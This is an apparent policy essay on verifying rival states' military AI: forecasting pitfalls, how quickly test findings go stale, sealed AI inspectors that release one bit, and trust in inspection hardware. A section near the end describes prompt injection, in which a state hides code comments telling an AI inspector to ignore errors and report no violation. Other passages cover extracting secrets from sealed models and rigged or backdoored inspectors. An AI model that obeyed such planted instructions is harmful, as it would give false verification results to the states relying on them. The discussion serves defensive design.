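Governments have often misjudged wars even when they had good counts of the other side's equipment. In 1990 Iraq had thousands of tanks and an army that had fought Iran for eight years. The Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group, predicted 45,000 American casualties in a war to free Kuwait, including 10,000 deaths. Joshua Epstein of the Brookings Institution used a mathematical model of attrition to forecast roughly 1,000 to 4,000 deaths, but about 150 Americans died in battle.

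Forecasts in 2022 overestimated the attacker, Russia. Troop numbers seemed to support American warnings that Kyiv could fall, since by one later estimate Russian troops outnumbered Ukrainian troops 12 to one north of the city. But many Russian units learned only at the last moment that they were going to war, and their supply columns could not keep up. Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien, reviewing the forecasts for CSIS in 2024, found that analysts had paid too much attention to Russia's modern equipment and official doctrine, and too little to Ukraine.

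In *Military Power* (2004), the political scientist Stephen Biddle offers an explanation that fits both cases. He found that the standard measures of material strength predicted the winners of twentieth-century wars little better than a coin toss, and he argues that victory depends mainly on how an army uses its forces. Since the First World War, weapons have been so deadly that troops survive only if they spread out, hide, move in small groups and keep the enemy under fire while they move. Mastering these methods, which Biddle calls the modern system, partly protects an army from better weapons. Armies that haven't mastered them suffer more as the enemy's technology improves. In 1991, many Iraqi crews piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them in. The sand did not stop American shells, and it showed gunners where to aim.

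On this theory, the strength of an AI weapon depends on the opponent as well as the weapon. A drone might destroy eight in ten tanks parked in the open but only one in ten that belong to a careful opponent.

One objection is that AI may make military skill easy to copy. Biddle's argument depends on skill being hard to acquire, because it takes years of training and officers who can act independently. But Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of Shield AI, points out in *The War Zone* that once a company has trained the best AI pilot, it can put a copy in every aircraft. If much of an army's skill were in the weights of its AI models, testing those weights would measure part of what Biddle says matters most. This argument is good for aerial combat, where software does most of the fighting, but weaker for a whole campaign, which also depends on things a copied pilot cannot fix, such as supply and generals'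 willingness to report bad news. Kuntz observes that new technologies have historically won wars only when armies also developed new ways of fighting with them.

Biddle's theory is also hard for a verifier to use, because outsiders can't easily see skill before a war. The theory therefore explains results better than it forecasts them.

### More realistic tests

Rivals could narrow these gaps with more realistic tests, but each kind of test would reveal something an army wants to keep secret.

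| Test | What it would add | What it would give away |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier chooses the questions | The prover can't train its model for them | What the verifier fears, and perhaps how it hides its own forces |
| The verifier briefly retrains the model first | Abilities that the prover has hidden | What the verifier knows how to do, and how well the model learns it |
| The two sides' systems fight a mock battle | Performance against an opponent who adapts | Tactics, radio signals and weaknesses, on both sides |
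| Whole units take part in a joint exercise | Evidence of supply, training and command | How each army plans and where it is slow |
| The prover opens a random sample of combat records | Results from a real war | Past targets and failures |

Mock battles are the most direct answer to the problem of adaptation, but they would also teach each side how to beat the other. Banger improved over five short fights against a program he had never faced, and an air force with a week of such fights would improve more. Knowing this, both sides would save their best tactics and some radio frequencies for a real war, so a poor performance might mean only that that side was holding back.

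The two states could limit the damage by having a neutral country's pilots play the enemy, but those pilots would learn both sides' methods and might fight differently from the real opponent. Joint exercises have a similar weakness, because an army can send its best unit and give it plenty of fuel and several months to prepare. The verifier would get a better test by choosing the unit itself and giving only a few days' notice. A competent army might agree to that, but one with the supply problems Russia had in 2022 would probably refuse.

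Combat records are less staged than test results. Ukraine already collects video of drone strikes, and units earn points for confirmed hits and exchange those points for equipment. A state could cryptographically commit to every flight record as its units filed them, including failures, and later let a sealed chip calculate the hit rate from a random sample. That rate would cover only one war against one enemy. Only states that had fought recently could provide it, and China has not fought a major war since 1979.

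## How long does a verified result stay true?

Suppose state B has a proof from 1 March that state A's model found 940 of the 1,000 hidden launchers. A crisis begins in June, and B's leaders want to know how well A's system works now. The proof is still valid, but it describes the system as it was on 1 March, and A's engineers have been working on the system since.

### What engineers can change

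| Change | Example | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Training the model again with a year's new satellite images | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Adding a few thousand pictures of a new camouflage net | Yes |
| Replacement | Installing a different model | Yes |
| Tools | Letting the model run a program that measures shadows | No |
| Instructions | Telling the model to check roads and tree lines first | No |
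| Data links | Adding radar images to the photographs | No |
| Computation per answer | Letting the model study each picture for ten times as long | No |

If B could compare A's cryptographic commitment with the weights now in use, it would detect any of the first three changes. It would miss the other four, which leave the weights unchanged. B also couldn't tell from a mismatch how much a change matters, because altering one weight changes the commitment as thoroughly as replacing the whole model.

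A could also commit to its instructions and tools, since they are files too. Data links are harder to cover because the data arriving through them changes constantly. The computation available for each answer depends on what else the army is doing with its chips that day.

Evaluators already treat tools as part of what they test. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a non-profit that tests AI, describes combining each model with a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and manages its work. METR tries out scaffolds on a small set of tasks and adjusts them before the main test. A state could keep improving its scaffold after the test.

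### More computation for each answer

Suppose A's model looks for ways to break into B's software, and 30 percent of its attempts produce an attack that works. A can try each attack on a copy of the software and discard the failures. If the attempts are independent, ten of them will produce at least one working attack about 97 percent of the time.

In practice, repeated attempts at the same task are not independent. METR gave a GPT-5 agent software tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, its overall success rate would be 50 percent, and unlimited retries would raise that only to about 67 percent. Longer reasoning may help more than retries, and Daley notes that it can give a model new capabilities without another training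 run.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, gives a rough idea of how much models gain from using more computation for each answer. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of some models that do this. The Pro versions of models from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 scored 1.8 to 3.0 points higher than the standard versions. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the difference equals roughly seven to eleven weeks of progress. Some of the difference may come from extra training if the paired versions don't share weights.

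### A simple model of decay

Let *q* be the chance that one update changes a system's military ability enough to matter, and let *n* be the number of updates since the last check. If updates are independent, the chance that the finding is still valid is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ

Suppose A updates its system every two weeks and *q* is 5 percent. The 5 percent is assumed, not measured. A quarter has 6.5 updates and a year has 26, so the finding has about a 72 percent chance of still being valid after a quarter and about a 26 percent chance after a year.

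To keep that probability at or above some level *r*, B has to check again before the number of updates exceeds ln *r* ÷ ln(1 − *q*). In the last column of this table, *r* is 90 percent.

| Assumed chance that an update matters | Still valid after a quarter | Still valid after a year | Updates B can allow between checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94% | 77% | 10 (20 weeks) |
| 5% | 72% | 26% | 2 (4 weeks) |
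| 10% | 50% | 6% | 1 (2 weeks) |
| 20% | 23% | 0.3% | None |

More frequent updates do not necessarily make a finding expire sooner. If A released a small patch every three days, and each had a 1 percent chance of making a material change, the finding would have a 74 percent chance of staying true for a quarter, about the same as in the original example. That chance depends on how many material changes A makes in a year, which is about 1.3 in both cases.

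Findings about a whole force expire faster than findings about one system. Suppose B has checked ten systems, A updates each of them independently every two weeks, and each update has a 5 percent chance of invalidating the finding for that system. The chance that all ten findings are still valid after a quarter is then less than 4 percent.

The formula understates how long a test's lower bound on A's strength stays true. If A keeps a copy of the tested file, later updates can make that bound less informative but not false. But a prediction about combat can fail even if A changes nothing, because B can change its camouflage, just as Russia changed its jamming to defeat Excalibur shells.

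### How fast do military systems change?

In January 2026 the Pentagon told its AI office to make it possible to field the latest models within 30 days of public release (Department of War, 2026). The department must treat this as a primary criterion when buying models. The 30 days is a target, so actual delays may be longer.

A military that met this target would replace its models about as often as companies release them. Thirteen models in turn held the record on Epoch AI's index between September 2024 and June 2026, with a new one every 53 days on average. OpenAI released seven numbered versions from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, or one every eight weeks. Four of the six replacements raised the score by more than two points, and the other two changed it by less than half a point.

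Two points is about the margin of error for a single model, and the index doesn't measure military ability. Still, these scores suggest that the chance of a material difference when a model is replaced is much higher than 5 percent. If the chance were two-thirds, a finding would still hold after two replacements, or about 16 weeks, only one time in nine. The 5 percent assumption fits routine patches better.

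The war in Ukraine shows how quickly armies change their equipment under pressure. CEPA, a Washington research institute, reports that the drone expert Samuel Bendett found new drones and defences against them appearing on a cycle of two weeks to three months. The war correspondent David Kirichenko thought the cycle typically took a few months but could take a few weeks. Elina Ribakova and Lucas Risinger, quoted in a Council on Foreign Relations article, write that a Ukrainian product could go from prototype to the front within weeks.

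Those estimates include hardware, and software can probably change faster. Anna Lovenko, who works for a Ukrainian software company, writes that updates must ship within 48 to 72 hours. Her company benefits from promoting fast development, so this may be closer to a goal than to the usual time.

AI progress also appears to be speeding up. METR (2026) found that the length of software task that leading models could complete doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In November 2026, METR reported on progress inside Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the result as capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If military systems sped up as much, and A made 2.6 material changes a year instead of 1.3, the chance that a finding stays true for a year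 would fall from 26 percent to about 7 percent.

The public can't fully check METR's estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR saw that evidence, but a rival government couldn't expect the same access.

Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before any later training, suggests an even sharper acceleration. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. This is a reason not to base a schedule of checks on the pace of earlier years, though it doesn't mean that military ability is growing seven times faster.

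### Tests that go out of date

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari observe in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that the chemical weapons treaty's procedures from 1997 largely still work in 2026, because chemical weapons have not fundamentally changed. But they estimate that AI capabilities change over 6 to 24 months, so inspectors would have to keep revising their procedures.

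A method that identified the nerve agent sarin in 1997 will still identify it now, because the molecule hasn't changed. A finding about a chemical plant can still expire, since the owner could start making something else the day after an inspection. Inspectors can return with the same methods, but an AI verifier may need a new test.

METR measures a model's ability by the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. By May 2026 it was warning that its existing tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours. An evaluation also takes at least one to two weeks. The roughly 1,000 test runs should take about a day, but the software often breaks, and people have to review runs in which the model may have cheated. If A updates its system every two weeks, it could install a new version before B received the results for the old one.

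### Keeping a finding current

B could ask for continuous attestation, notice of updates or an agreed freeze, or it could monitor A's ability to retrain instead of the version A is using now. Each option would have a different drawback for A if it had to patch quickly in a war.

| Remedy | What B would know | What it would cost A in a war |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous attestation | Which version A is running | B could see when A responds to its tactics |
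| Notice of updates | Which changes A considers important | Advance notice would give B time to prepare |
| Agreed freeze | That the tested version is still in use | A could not repair weaknesses |
| Monitoring the ability to retrain | How soon A could field something better | B could estimate how long a surprise attack method would work |

With continuous attestation, A's hardware would sign a new record of the weights and software it runs every day or after every update. B would learn of a change quickly, but would need another test to learn whether it mattered. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommends that the Pentagon expand its use of standard tests that compare models and track their progress. If A tested its models continuously, it could send B a new score with each record.

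Daley wants attestation to run continuously or during training, so that a verifier can learn of a prohibited model before its owner has copied it. He warns that the attestation records could also expose a laboratory's working rhythm. In a war, their timing would reveal even more. If state A's records changed four days after state B switched on a new jammer, B could infer that the jammer had worked and that A had needed four days to respond.

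A could hide the timing of its updates by sending B one commitment a week, each made with a new random number so that the code would change even if the software had not. If A let B check those commitments months later, B would have a reliable history of A's updates but would not know whether A had changed the software recently.

Giving notice of updates would be cheaper and would need no special chips. The United States may already be creating the necessary records. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), a presidential memorandum from June directs agencies to ensure that no AI system on which American forces depend is modified without prior approval. Officials could use those approvals to write the notices.

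The drawback of notices is that A would decide which updates were important enough to report, and it might not know until it had tested them. Thirty days' advance notice would also be far too slow for a war like Ukraine's. Giving notice 30 days after an update would be easier to accept. If A updated its system every two weeks, B would be unaware of about two updates at any time. If each had a 5 percent chance of mattering, B could still be about 90 percent sure that nothing important had changed in the last 30 days, provided A reported honestly.

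Under a freeze, both states would agree not to change certain systems for a fixed period. B's finding about A's system would stay valid if the freeze covered tools, instructions, data links and computation as well as weights. A recent debate between AI companies shows what a narrower freeze could miss. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that each company adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, and not pass a limit until it could monitor and understand its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, later training that teaches models to solve problems and write code.

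The gains from that later stage can be large. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. At 14 points a year, the 22-point difference equals about 19 months of progress. He adds that companies could use a pause in pretraining to find better ways to train models.

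A freeze would be the most harmful remedy for A in a war, because A could not respond to new jamming or repair a flaw that B had discovered. A wartime exception would prevent that harm, but it would also end the freeze just when B most needed its finding to be accurate. Freezes are therefore more realistic for systems that seldom need urgent changes, such as some software that warns of nuclear attack, than for drones.

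B could also estimate how quickly A could field a better system, instead of trying to keep up with each new version. It would look at A's chips, data and engineers, and at how long A takes to get a correction to its units. The Department of War already wants similar figures for its own use, and has ordered its AI office to measure how fast seven leading projects deploy their systems and report the results every month.

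Suppose A needs at least six weeks to train, test and field a much better model. B's findings would then probably still be a good guide after three weeks, unless A had already started work on the new model when B checked. A could keep patching as often as it liked, but B would also learn from the six-week minimum that a new kind of jammer might work for that long.

This approach predicts large improvements better than small ones. Almost any army with suitable engineers can fine-tune a model, and the resulting small changes may be enough to defeat an enemy's latest countermeasure.

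## Could an AI inspector examine secrets without passing them on?

A rival has to inspect military AI repeatedly to keep its findings current, and human inspectors learn more on every visit. An inspector who has spent a week reading the software that controls a missile force can't forget how it works, and their government will want to know. An AI inspector could read the same software and report only the one finding that both states had agreed in advance to release. The states would then erase its memory. Scher and Thiergart call AI-enabled verification under-explored and think it may be especially effective, but only if AI becomes capable and safe enough.

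### The millionaires' problem

In 1982 the computer scientist Andrew Yao asked how two millionaires could find out who was richer without telling each other what they owned. Rival states have a similar problem if they want to know which is stronger without showing what they have. In the standard solution, the millionaires express the comparison as a circuit of simple logical steps. One of them scrambles the circuit, and the other runs it without being able to read the values passing through, so they learn only who is richer.

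This works because "richer" has an exact definition. Suppose instead that state B wants to know whether state A's command system can launch strikes without human approval. Nobody can list in advance every form that approval might take in millions of lines of unfamiliar code, so somebody has to read the code and judge.

The two states could scramble a whole AI model and have it judge, but this is very slow. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites a speed of about five minutes per token for a model with 7 billion weights. The version that Rajore and colleagues timed was much faster, but an inspector might have to read a lot of code and reason about it at length.

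### A model as the trusted third party

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting a capable AI model act as a neutral expert. In a Trusted Capable Model Environment, the two sides agree on the model, its instructions, what data may go in and what answers may come out. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores customers' private data unsafely. The model reads the company's code and databases, but can answer only "YES" or "NO".

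In such an environment, the model must be stateless, meaning it keeps nothing from one job to the next. The system must control how information flows in and out, and let both sides verify those controls. The model must also be trustworthy and able to do the task. Shumailov and colleagues imagine an extreme version in which engineers build an open model permanently into a chip and compare X-ray images of the chip with its blueprints. The chip would run inside a metal cage that blocks radio signals, and cutting the power would clear its memory.

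These safeguards are weaker than a cryptographic proof, because ordinary language is imprecise and nobody can prove that a model answered exactly the question the two sides had in mind. A model can also fail at simple tasks. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to check whether a network was coloured with three colours so that no two connected points matched. It was right only 35 percent of the time, although it wrote a correct program for the check more often than that. Today's leading models are far more capable, but it still makes sense to use ordinary programs for anything the two sides can define exactly and save the model for questions of judgement.

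### What a sealed model gave away

Duddu and He built a working version, which they call a trusted model environment, in September 2026. It runs small open models inside a sealed chip, or trusted execution environment. The seal doesn't stop a model from revealing secrets in its answers, so they trained the model to resist questions designed to extract protected information. A second model also checks each answer and rewrites any that reveal too much.

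In one test, outsiders asked a model questions about a private document. Some questions were attacks, and others were indirect attempts to get protected details, such as asking the model to describe them or spell them out. The table shows the share of answers that revealed protected information, either word for word or paraphrased.

| Model | Attacks, no defences | Attacks, both defences | Indirect questions, no defences | Indirect questions, both defences |
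|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 100% | 3% | 64% | 2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 1% | 49% | 5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59% | 2% | 66% | 3% |

The defences lowered the models' scores on this task by less than two points out of 100. In another test, where the models had to find what several private lists had in common, Gemma's score fell by 14 points. An answer usually took 11 or 12 seconds, or about 40 if the second model had to rewrite it.

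These are good results for a first attempt, but 3 percent is high for military secrets. If each answer had an independent 3 percent chance of revealing something, the chance of at least one leak in 50 answers would be 78 percent. The true rate may be higher, because Duddu and He used the same model, Qwen3-8B, to block leaks and to count the ones that got through, so it could have missed the same leaks twice. They also told the system in advance which details to protect. A state could list its secret frequencies and locations, but it might not recognise every fact that a rival would find useful.

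Even the pattern of a search can reveal information. Someone watching which records a model opened could pick out a relevant one 63 percent of the time. Duddu and He cut this to 5 percent by making the model read every record for every question, but that would be too slow for more than about 100,000 records.

### From a signed plan to an appeal

An open-source prototype called auditor in a box avoids most of the danger of free-text answers by releasing very little information. It has run example plans in a real trusted execution environment. States A and B could use the same procedure to settle their question about the command system.

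The two states would start by writing a plan that lists the data going in, every program and instruction the machine will run, and the form of the answer. The question might be whether any sequence of events could make the system order a strike before an officer had approved that target. The states would have to decide whether an officer who approved a list of 50 targets at once had approved each of them. They could test different wordings of the question on invented command systems to see how the model interpreted each wording. Once both states had signed the plan, the machine would run only that plan.

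A would then encrypt its code, settings and logs so that only the sealed machine could read them. An open model, whose weights both states could study beforehand, would examine the material and reach a conclusion, but its reasoning would stay inside the machine. Whatever the model did, a short conventional program would limit its answer to a single bit: 0 for no violation found, or 1 for a possible violation. Both states could check that program line by line.

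Suppose the model finds a routine that fires without waiting for approval, and B receives a 1. A knows that the routine belongs to a training simulator, so it appeals. It submits records to the model showing that engineers leave the routine out of the version they install on launchers, and proposes a further question to confirm this. The model considers the appeal inside the box, under instructions that both states have signed. B learns that A has cleared itself but does not see the records.

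An honest state should usually have evidence that clears it, so the two sides could make the inspector very sensitive, accepting more false alarms to miss fewer violations. A dishonest state might keep submitting excuses until one worked, so the prototype's design includes a public log of every appeal, including failed ones, with a few words on why each successful one worked. Rival states might want to leave out these explanations, since "routine used only in simulator" would tell B something about how A trains its officers.

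False alarms would also matter more between armies than between companies. If the inspector wrongly raised an alarm in 2 percent of its checks, weekly checks would produce about one false alarm a year. During a crisis, B's leaders might act on a false alarm before the appeal was heard.

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) provides some evidence of how well a model can judge code it isn't allowed to reveal. An AI auditor examined the code behind 21 published computer science papers and answered another AI system's questions with only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". When Rowstron paired each set of code with the wrong paper, the system detected the mismatch every time. It also found that a draft of Rowstron's paper described a limit on questions that was missing from his own code.

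Answers to questions of degree were less reliable. Three questions asked whether the code was complete and tested, how polished it was, and whether its cryptography was correct. Of the 63 answers to these, 18 changed when Rowstron swapped the papers but kept the code the same. A hidden way around human approval would probably be harder to spot than a mismatched paper, and two states might disagree about what counts as approval. Rowstron simulated the sealed machine and used a model on Google's servers, so real secrets would have left the machine.

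### How much can one bit give away?

A check that releases one bit a week gives away at most 52 bits a year. At that rate, the 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3's weights would take about 240 billion years to leak. Most answers would carry less than one bit, because B would already expect them. If *p* is the chance of an alarm, the average information in an answer is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

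When *p* is 1 percent, this comes to 0.08 bits, or about four bits over a year.

The limit has to count every outcome that B can tell apart. Rowstron's auditor has four possible answers, so each answer carries up to two bits, and a session of 40 questions can release up to 80 bits. That is too few to reveal a whole 256-bit encryption key, but B could get the key in four sessions by asking for it piece by piece. The states would therefore need a limit for the whole agreement as well as for each session.

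*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) finds that even accurate exchanges between AI systems can add up to substantial disclosures, and that sessions that end early can contribute. B might also learn something from how long an answer takes. Rowstron suggests preventing this by always replying after a fixed time, such as 20 minutes.

However, the number of bits B learns doesn't measure the harm to A. Ten yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one of 1,024 squares on a map, which could lead B to a hidden command post. A single answer could show that A's drones stop working when they lose their satellite link. A could refuse to sign a plan containing such questions, but it might miss one that looked harmless and became dangerous when B combined the answer with other intelligence.

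Daley wants a technical body to test for leaks by repeating questions and combining the answers with other data. He cites a study of six verification tasks, which suggests that such testing is possible on a small scale. No safeguard in the box could limit what B's spies learned elsewhere. If A and B used the box to settle which was stronger, the answer itself might be what the weaker state most wanted to hide.

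### Hostile files and missing evidence

A could try to deceive the inspector by hiding instructions in its own files, a technique called prompt injection. A comment in the code, for example, might tell the model to ignore errors and report no violation. The filter at the exit would not stop the false report, because 0 is a permitted answer. Since the model is open, A could test different wordings on its own copy until one worked.

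Rowstron's defence is to make cheating leave evidence. The prover has to hash every file before the session, so it can't change the files in response to the questions, and both sides sign a record of what the auditor read. The verifier can also ask whether any file contains instructions aimed at an AI. Fear of a lawsuit might then be enough to stop companies from cheating, but rival states have no court to deter them in this way, and in Rowstron's design only the prover can decrypt the detailed record. A and B might do better to agree to have several different models examine the same files, since wording that fools one may not fool the others.

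An honest state's files could also confuse the model, especially if they used an old programming language or a coding style that was rare in its training data. The plan could let the model answer "unsure", but B would have to decide in advance how many such answers to tolerate.

Some questions depend on facts that are not in any file. A's code may require an officer to turn a key before each strike, but the model can't detect whether soldiers have taped the key in the "on" position. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) gives another example, a drug designed by AI whose properties somebody has to measure in a laboratory. It also cites earlier work showing limits on how quickly anyone can check such claims, even when there are no secrets to protect.

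The model also can't verify that the software A submits is the software on its launchers. The system Cankaya describes guards against such substitution by making the prover commit to its records before the verifier chooses a sample. A and B could do something similar by letting human inspectors choose launchers on the day of a visit and copy the hash of the software on each one. The box would then accept only files that matched those hashes. This would make it hard for A to prepare a clean version for inspection, but it would not cover launchers that B didn't know about or software that A installed after the visit.

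### Who inspects whom

States have little experience using an inspector that belongs to neither side for this kind of work. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, examines 99 verification arrangements in 31 arms control agreements. In agreements between two states, 58 of 61 arrangements relied on the states' own inspectors. In agreements among three or more states, 53 percent did, 26 percent used a body created by the treaty, and 21 percent used another outside body. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University whose data the paper used, explains that two states can manage to inspect each other but hundreds cannot.

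An AI inspector approved by both rivals would be more like an international body than like the American and Soviet teams that watched each other's factories. The closest precedents may be challenge inspections, which a state requests when it suspects another of cheating. International bodies handled nine of the 13 arrangements for challenge inspections, but only 21 percent of all arrangements. This suggests that states value a neutral inspector when one accuses another, though the 13 cases are a small sample and come mostly from agreements with many members.

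Rivals have also accepted some of the most thorough inspections on record when their own people did the work. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as the depth of access and whether inspections happened automatically. New START scored 57, the earlier START I treaty on long-range nuclear weapons 59, and the 1987 missile treaty 54. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has many members and no inspectors, scored 19. Wan and colleagues chose the weights for each feature, so the exact ranking is partly a judgement. They attribute the high scores to both superpowers having the incentive and ability to demand strict checks, and they expect deep access to AI systems to be much harder to justify. A sealed inspector could make such access more acceptable, provided both states were satisfied that nobody had rigged it.

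Human inspectors can still notice things nobody thought to ask about. In 1991, inspectors photographed trucks leaving an Iraqi base. A machine limited to one agreed question about the base's files would not have reported them. Rival states would probably need people to watch the sites and check which software was on the launchers. They could use the sealed model to examine code that they would never let the inspectors read.

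## How could both sides check that the inspector is not rigged?

An AI inspector that reads state A's secrets and gives state B a one-bit answer is useful only if both states trust it. A fears that it will send B more than the agreed answer, and B fears that it will report no violation when it has found one. Whoever builds the inspector could arrange either. If A builds it, it might be designed to overlook certain files. If B builds it, it might contain a hidden transmitter or raise false alarms that B could use as a pretext. A neutral builder might secretly be working for one of them.

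Nuclear inspectors have faced this problem since the 1980s, with much simpler instruments.

### Detectors that the host could take apart

The neutron detectors used under the 1987 missile treaty showed whether the missile in a sealed canister had one warhead or three. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, an American team measured permitted SS-25s and banned SS-20s at Soviet bases in the summer of 1989, and its Soviet escorts confirmed the results, which became the benchmark. At later inspections both sides recorded the data, and the Soviets had to open the canister if a reading differed from the benchmark by more than 50 percent. The inspectors could also choose one canister at random and have it opened, whatever the detector showed. This was a strong safeguard because it tested the detector against something the inspectors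 could see.

The START I treaty let the host examine the inspectors' radiation detectors. Under the US State Department's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment*, the inspecting state gave the host a sample of each model, which the host had 30 days to accept or reject. When the sets to be used in inspections arrived, the host could partly dismantle them while the inspectors watched. The inspectors then used a known radioactive source to check that the detectors still worked, and locked them in tamper-proof containers. At each inspection, the inspectors chose which set to use, but the host's escorts took the measurements.

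These rules suited a device that only counted neutrons. Even so, the checks under New START mostly confirmed that the detectors responded to a test source, with little or no testing for tampering in the counter's software, according to *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024). The stakes were also lower than they would be for an AI inspector. Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues point out in *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance* that inspectors under both START treaties used detectors to confirm that objects were not nuclear, and never measured actual warheads.

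### A red light or a green light

A treaty limiting stored warheads might require inspectors to measure them, but a warhead's radiation reveals secrets of its design. Researchers have therefore worked since the early 1990s on information barriers that display only a pass or a fail.

Each side needs a different assurance about such a device, and the field calls the two processes for getting it certification and authentication. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) describes certification as how the host satisfies itself that the device will not release secrets, and authentication as how the inspecting state satisfies itself that the result reflects the real object. *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* (Brotz) reduces both to one requirement, that the equipment does what the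 parties agreed and nothing more.

Each side wants to be the last to examine the device in private, but whichever side goes last could tamper with it. The host could add a switch that makes every result a pass, and the inspecting state could add a transmitter. MacArthur and colleagues propose that the two sides design the device together and that the host then certifies several identical copies. The inspecting state picks one at random to use and takes at least one other home to dismantle.

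Suppose A prepares ten copies of the inspector, and B uses one and takes four home. A would have the best chance of producing a false result if it rigged two copies, but that chance is only one in nine. B's laboratory would find a rigged copy two times in three, provided it could recognise one.

*AVNG System Demonstration* describes one of many prototypes, a Russian device for measuring plutonium that its builders demonstrated to American and Russian observers at Sarov in June 2009. The device showed only red and green lights in secure mode, but displayed full data on unclassified material in open mode. Observers could see it working in open mode, but this could not prove that secure mode worked the same way.

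A single light can also reveal more than it seems to. Reinhardt and colleagues simulated a container holding caesium and one of two other radioactive materials, with the host trying to hide which one. At one setting, a barrier that showed only "valid" or "invalid" could reveal almost 0.8 bits of this one-bit secret in the worst case. A stricter setting revealed very little. The two sides would have to calculate and test which settings protect the secret, since they couldn't tell from the display.

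Kütt and Glaser concluded in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019) that almost thirty years of research on inspecting warheads had produced no widely accepted system. Nobody had built a device that a host would allow near a real warhead and whose readings an inspector would believe. Kütt and Glaser blamed a lack of trust in the electronics.

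### Comparing warheads without measuring them

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposed a way to avoid recording the secret at all. The host secretly loads each detector in a grid with a starting count, equal to an agreed total minus the count a genuine warhead would add. It then fires neutrons through the object being inspected onto the grid. If the total is 5,000 and a genuine warhead would add 3,200 at one spot, the host loads 1,800 there. A genuine warhead therefore brings every detector to about 5,000, and the inspector sees a blank picture.

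The inspector decides at random which grid goes with which object, to stop the host from loading a special grid to suit a fake. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50 percent after one round and 95 percent after five. In a later experiment, Sébastien Philippe and colleagues compared objects without revealing the objects' designs (Cosmos, *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging*).

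In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, reviewed the idea. They thought the inspector's late choice was one of its most valuable features, because it builds confidence even if the host owns the detector. But a match shows only that the objects are alike, so without a reference warhead that the inspector trusts, they could all be empty containers. A failed match is also dangerous for the host because it exposes part of what the host loaded, and a slightly misplaced warhead could cause one.

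States could use late choice with AI inspectors too. A would commit to a fixed set of files, and the two states would commit to several inspecting models. B would then choose which model examined which files, so A could not tailor its files to one model's weaknesses. But B would still need a reason to believe that at least some of the models had not been rigged.

### A processor too simple to hide anything

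Kütt and Glaser built an information barrier around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s, because its 6502 processor dates from the 1970s, before anyone had a reason to rig it. A modern processor has billions of transistors, while the 6502 has 4,237, and enthusiasts have mapped all of them. The device could tell similar radiation sources apart in two or three minutes.

It could do the small jobs on which the AI inspector's safety depends, such as comparing two answers or limiting the output to one bit, but it could not run the inspector itself. At 10,000 multiplications a second, it would need about eight days to produce a single token from a model with 7 billion weights.

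The chips that run the model would remain a problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, the proposal for recording a data center's traffic, cites a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, who found that no single technique gives enough assurance about a chip against a highly capable adversary. A hostile factory could tamper with the material of the transistors, and a software update could not repair the damage.

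### Why reading the code is not enough

Even if both states trust the chips and have read every line of the inspector's code, the machine could still be rigged. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained why in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984).

A compiler is a program that translates the source code people write into the instructions a machine runs. Thompson described a compiler that added a secret way in whenever it translated the program that checks passwords. It also recognised its own source code and added both tricks to every new version of itself. Its author could then delete the tricks from the compiler's source code. Anyone who read that code would find nothing wrong, but the compiler would still add the secret way in.

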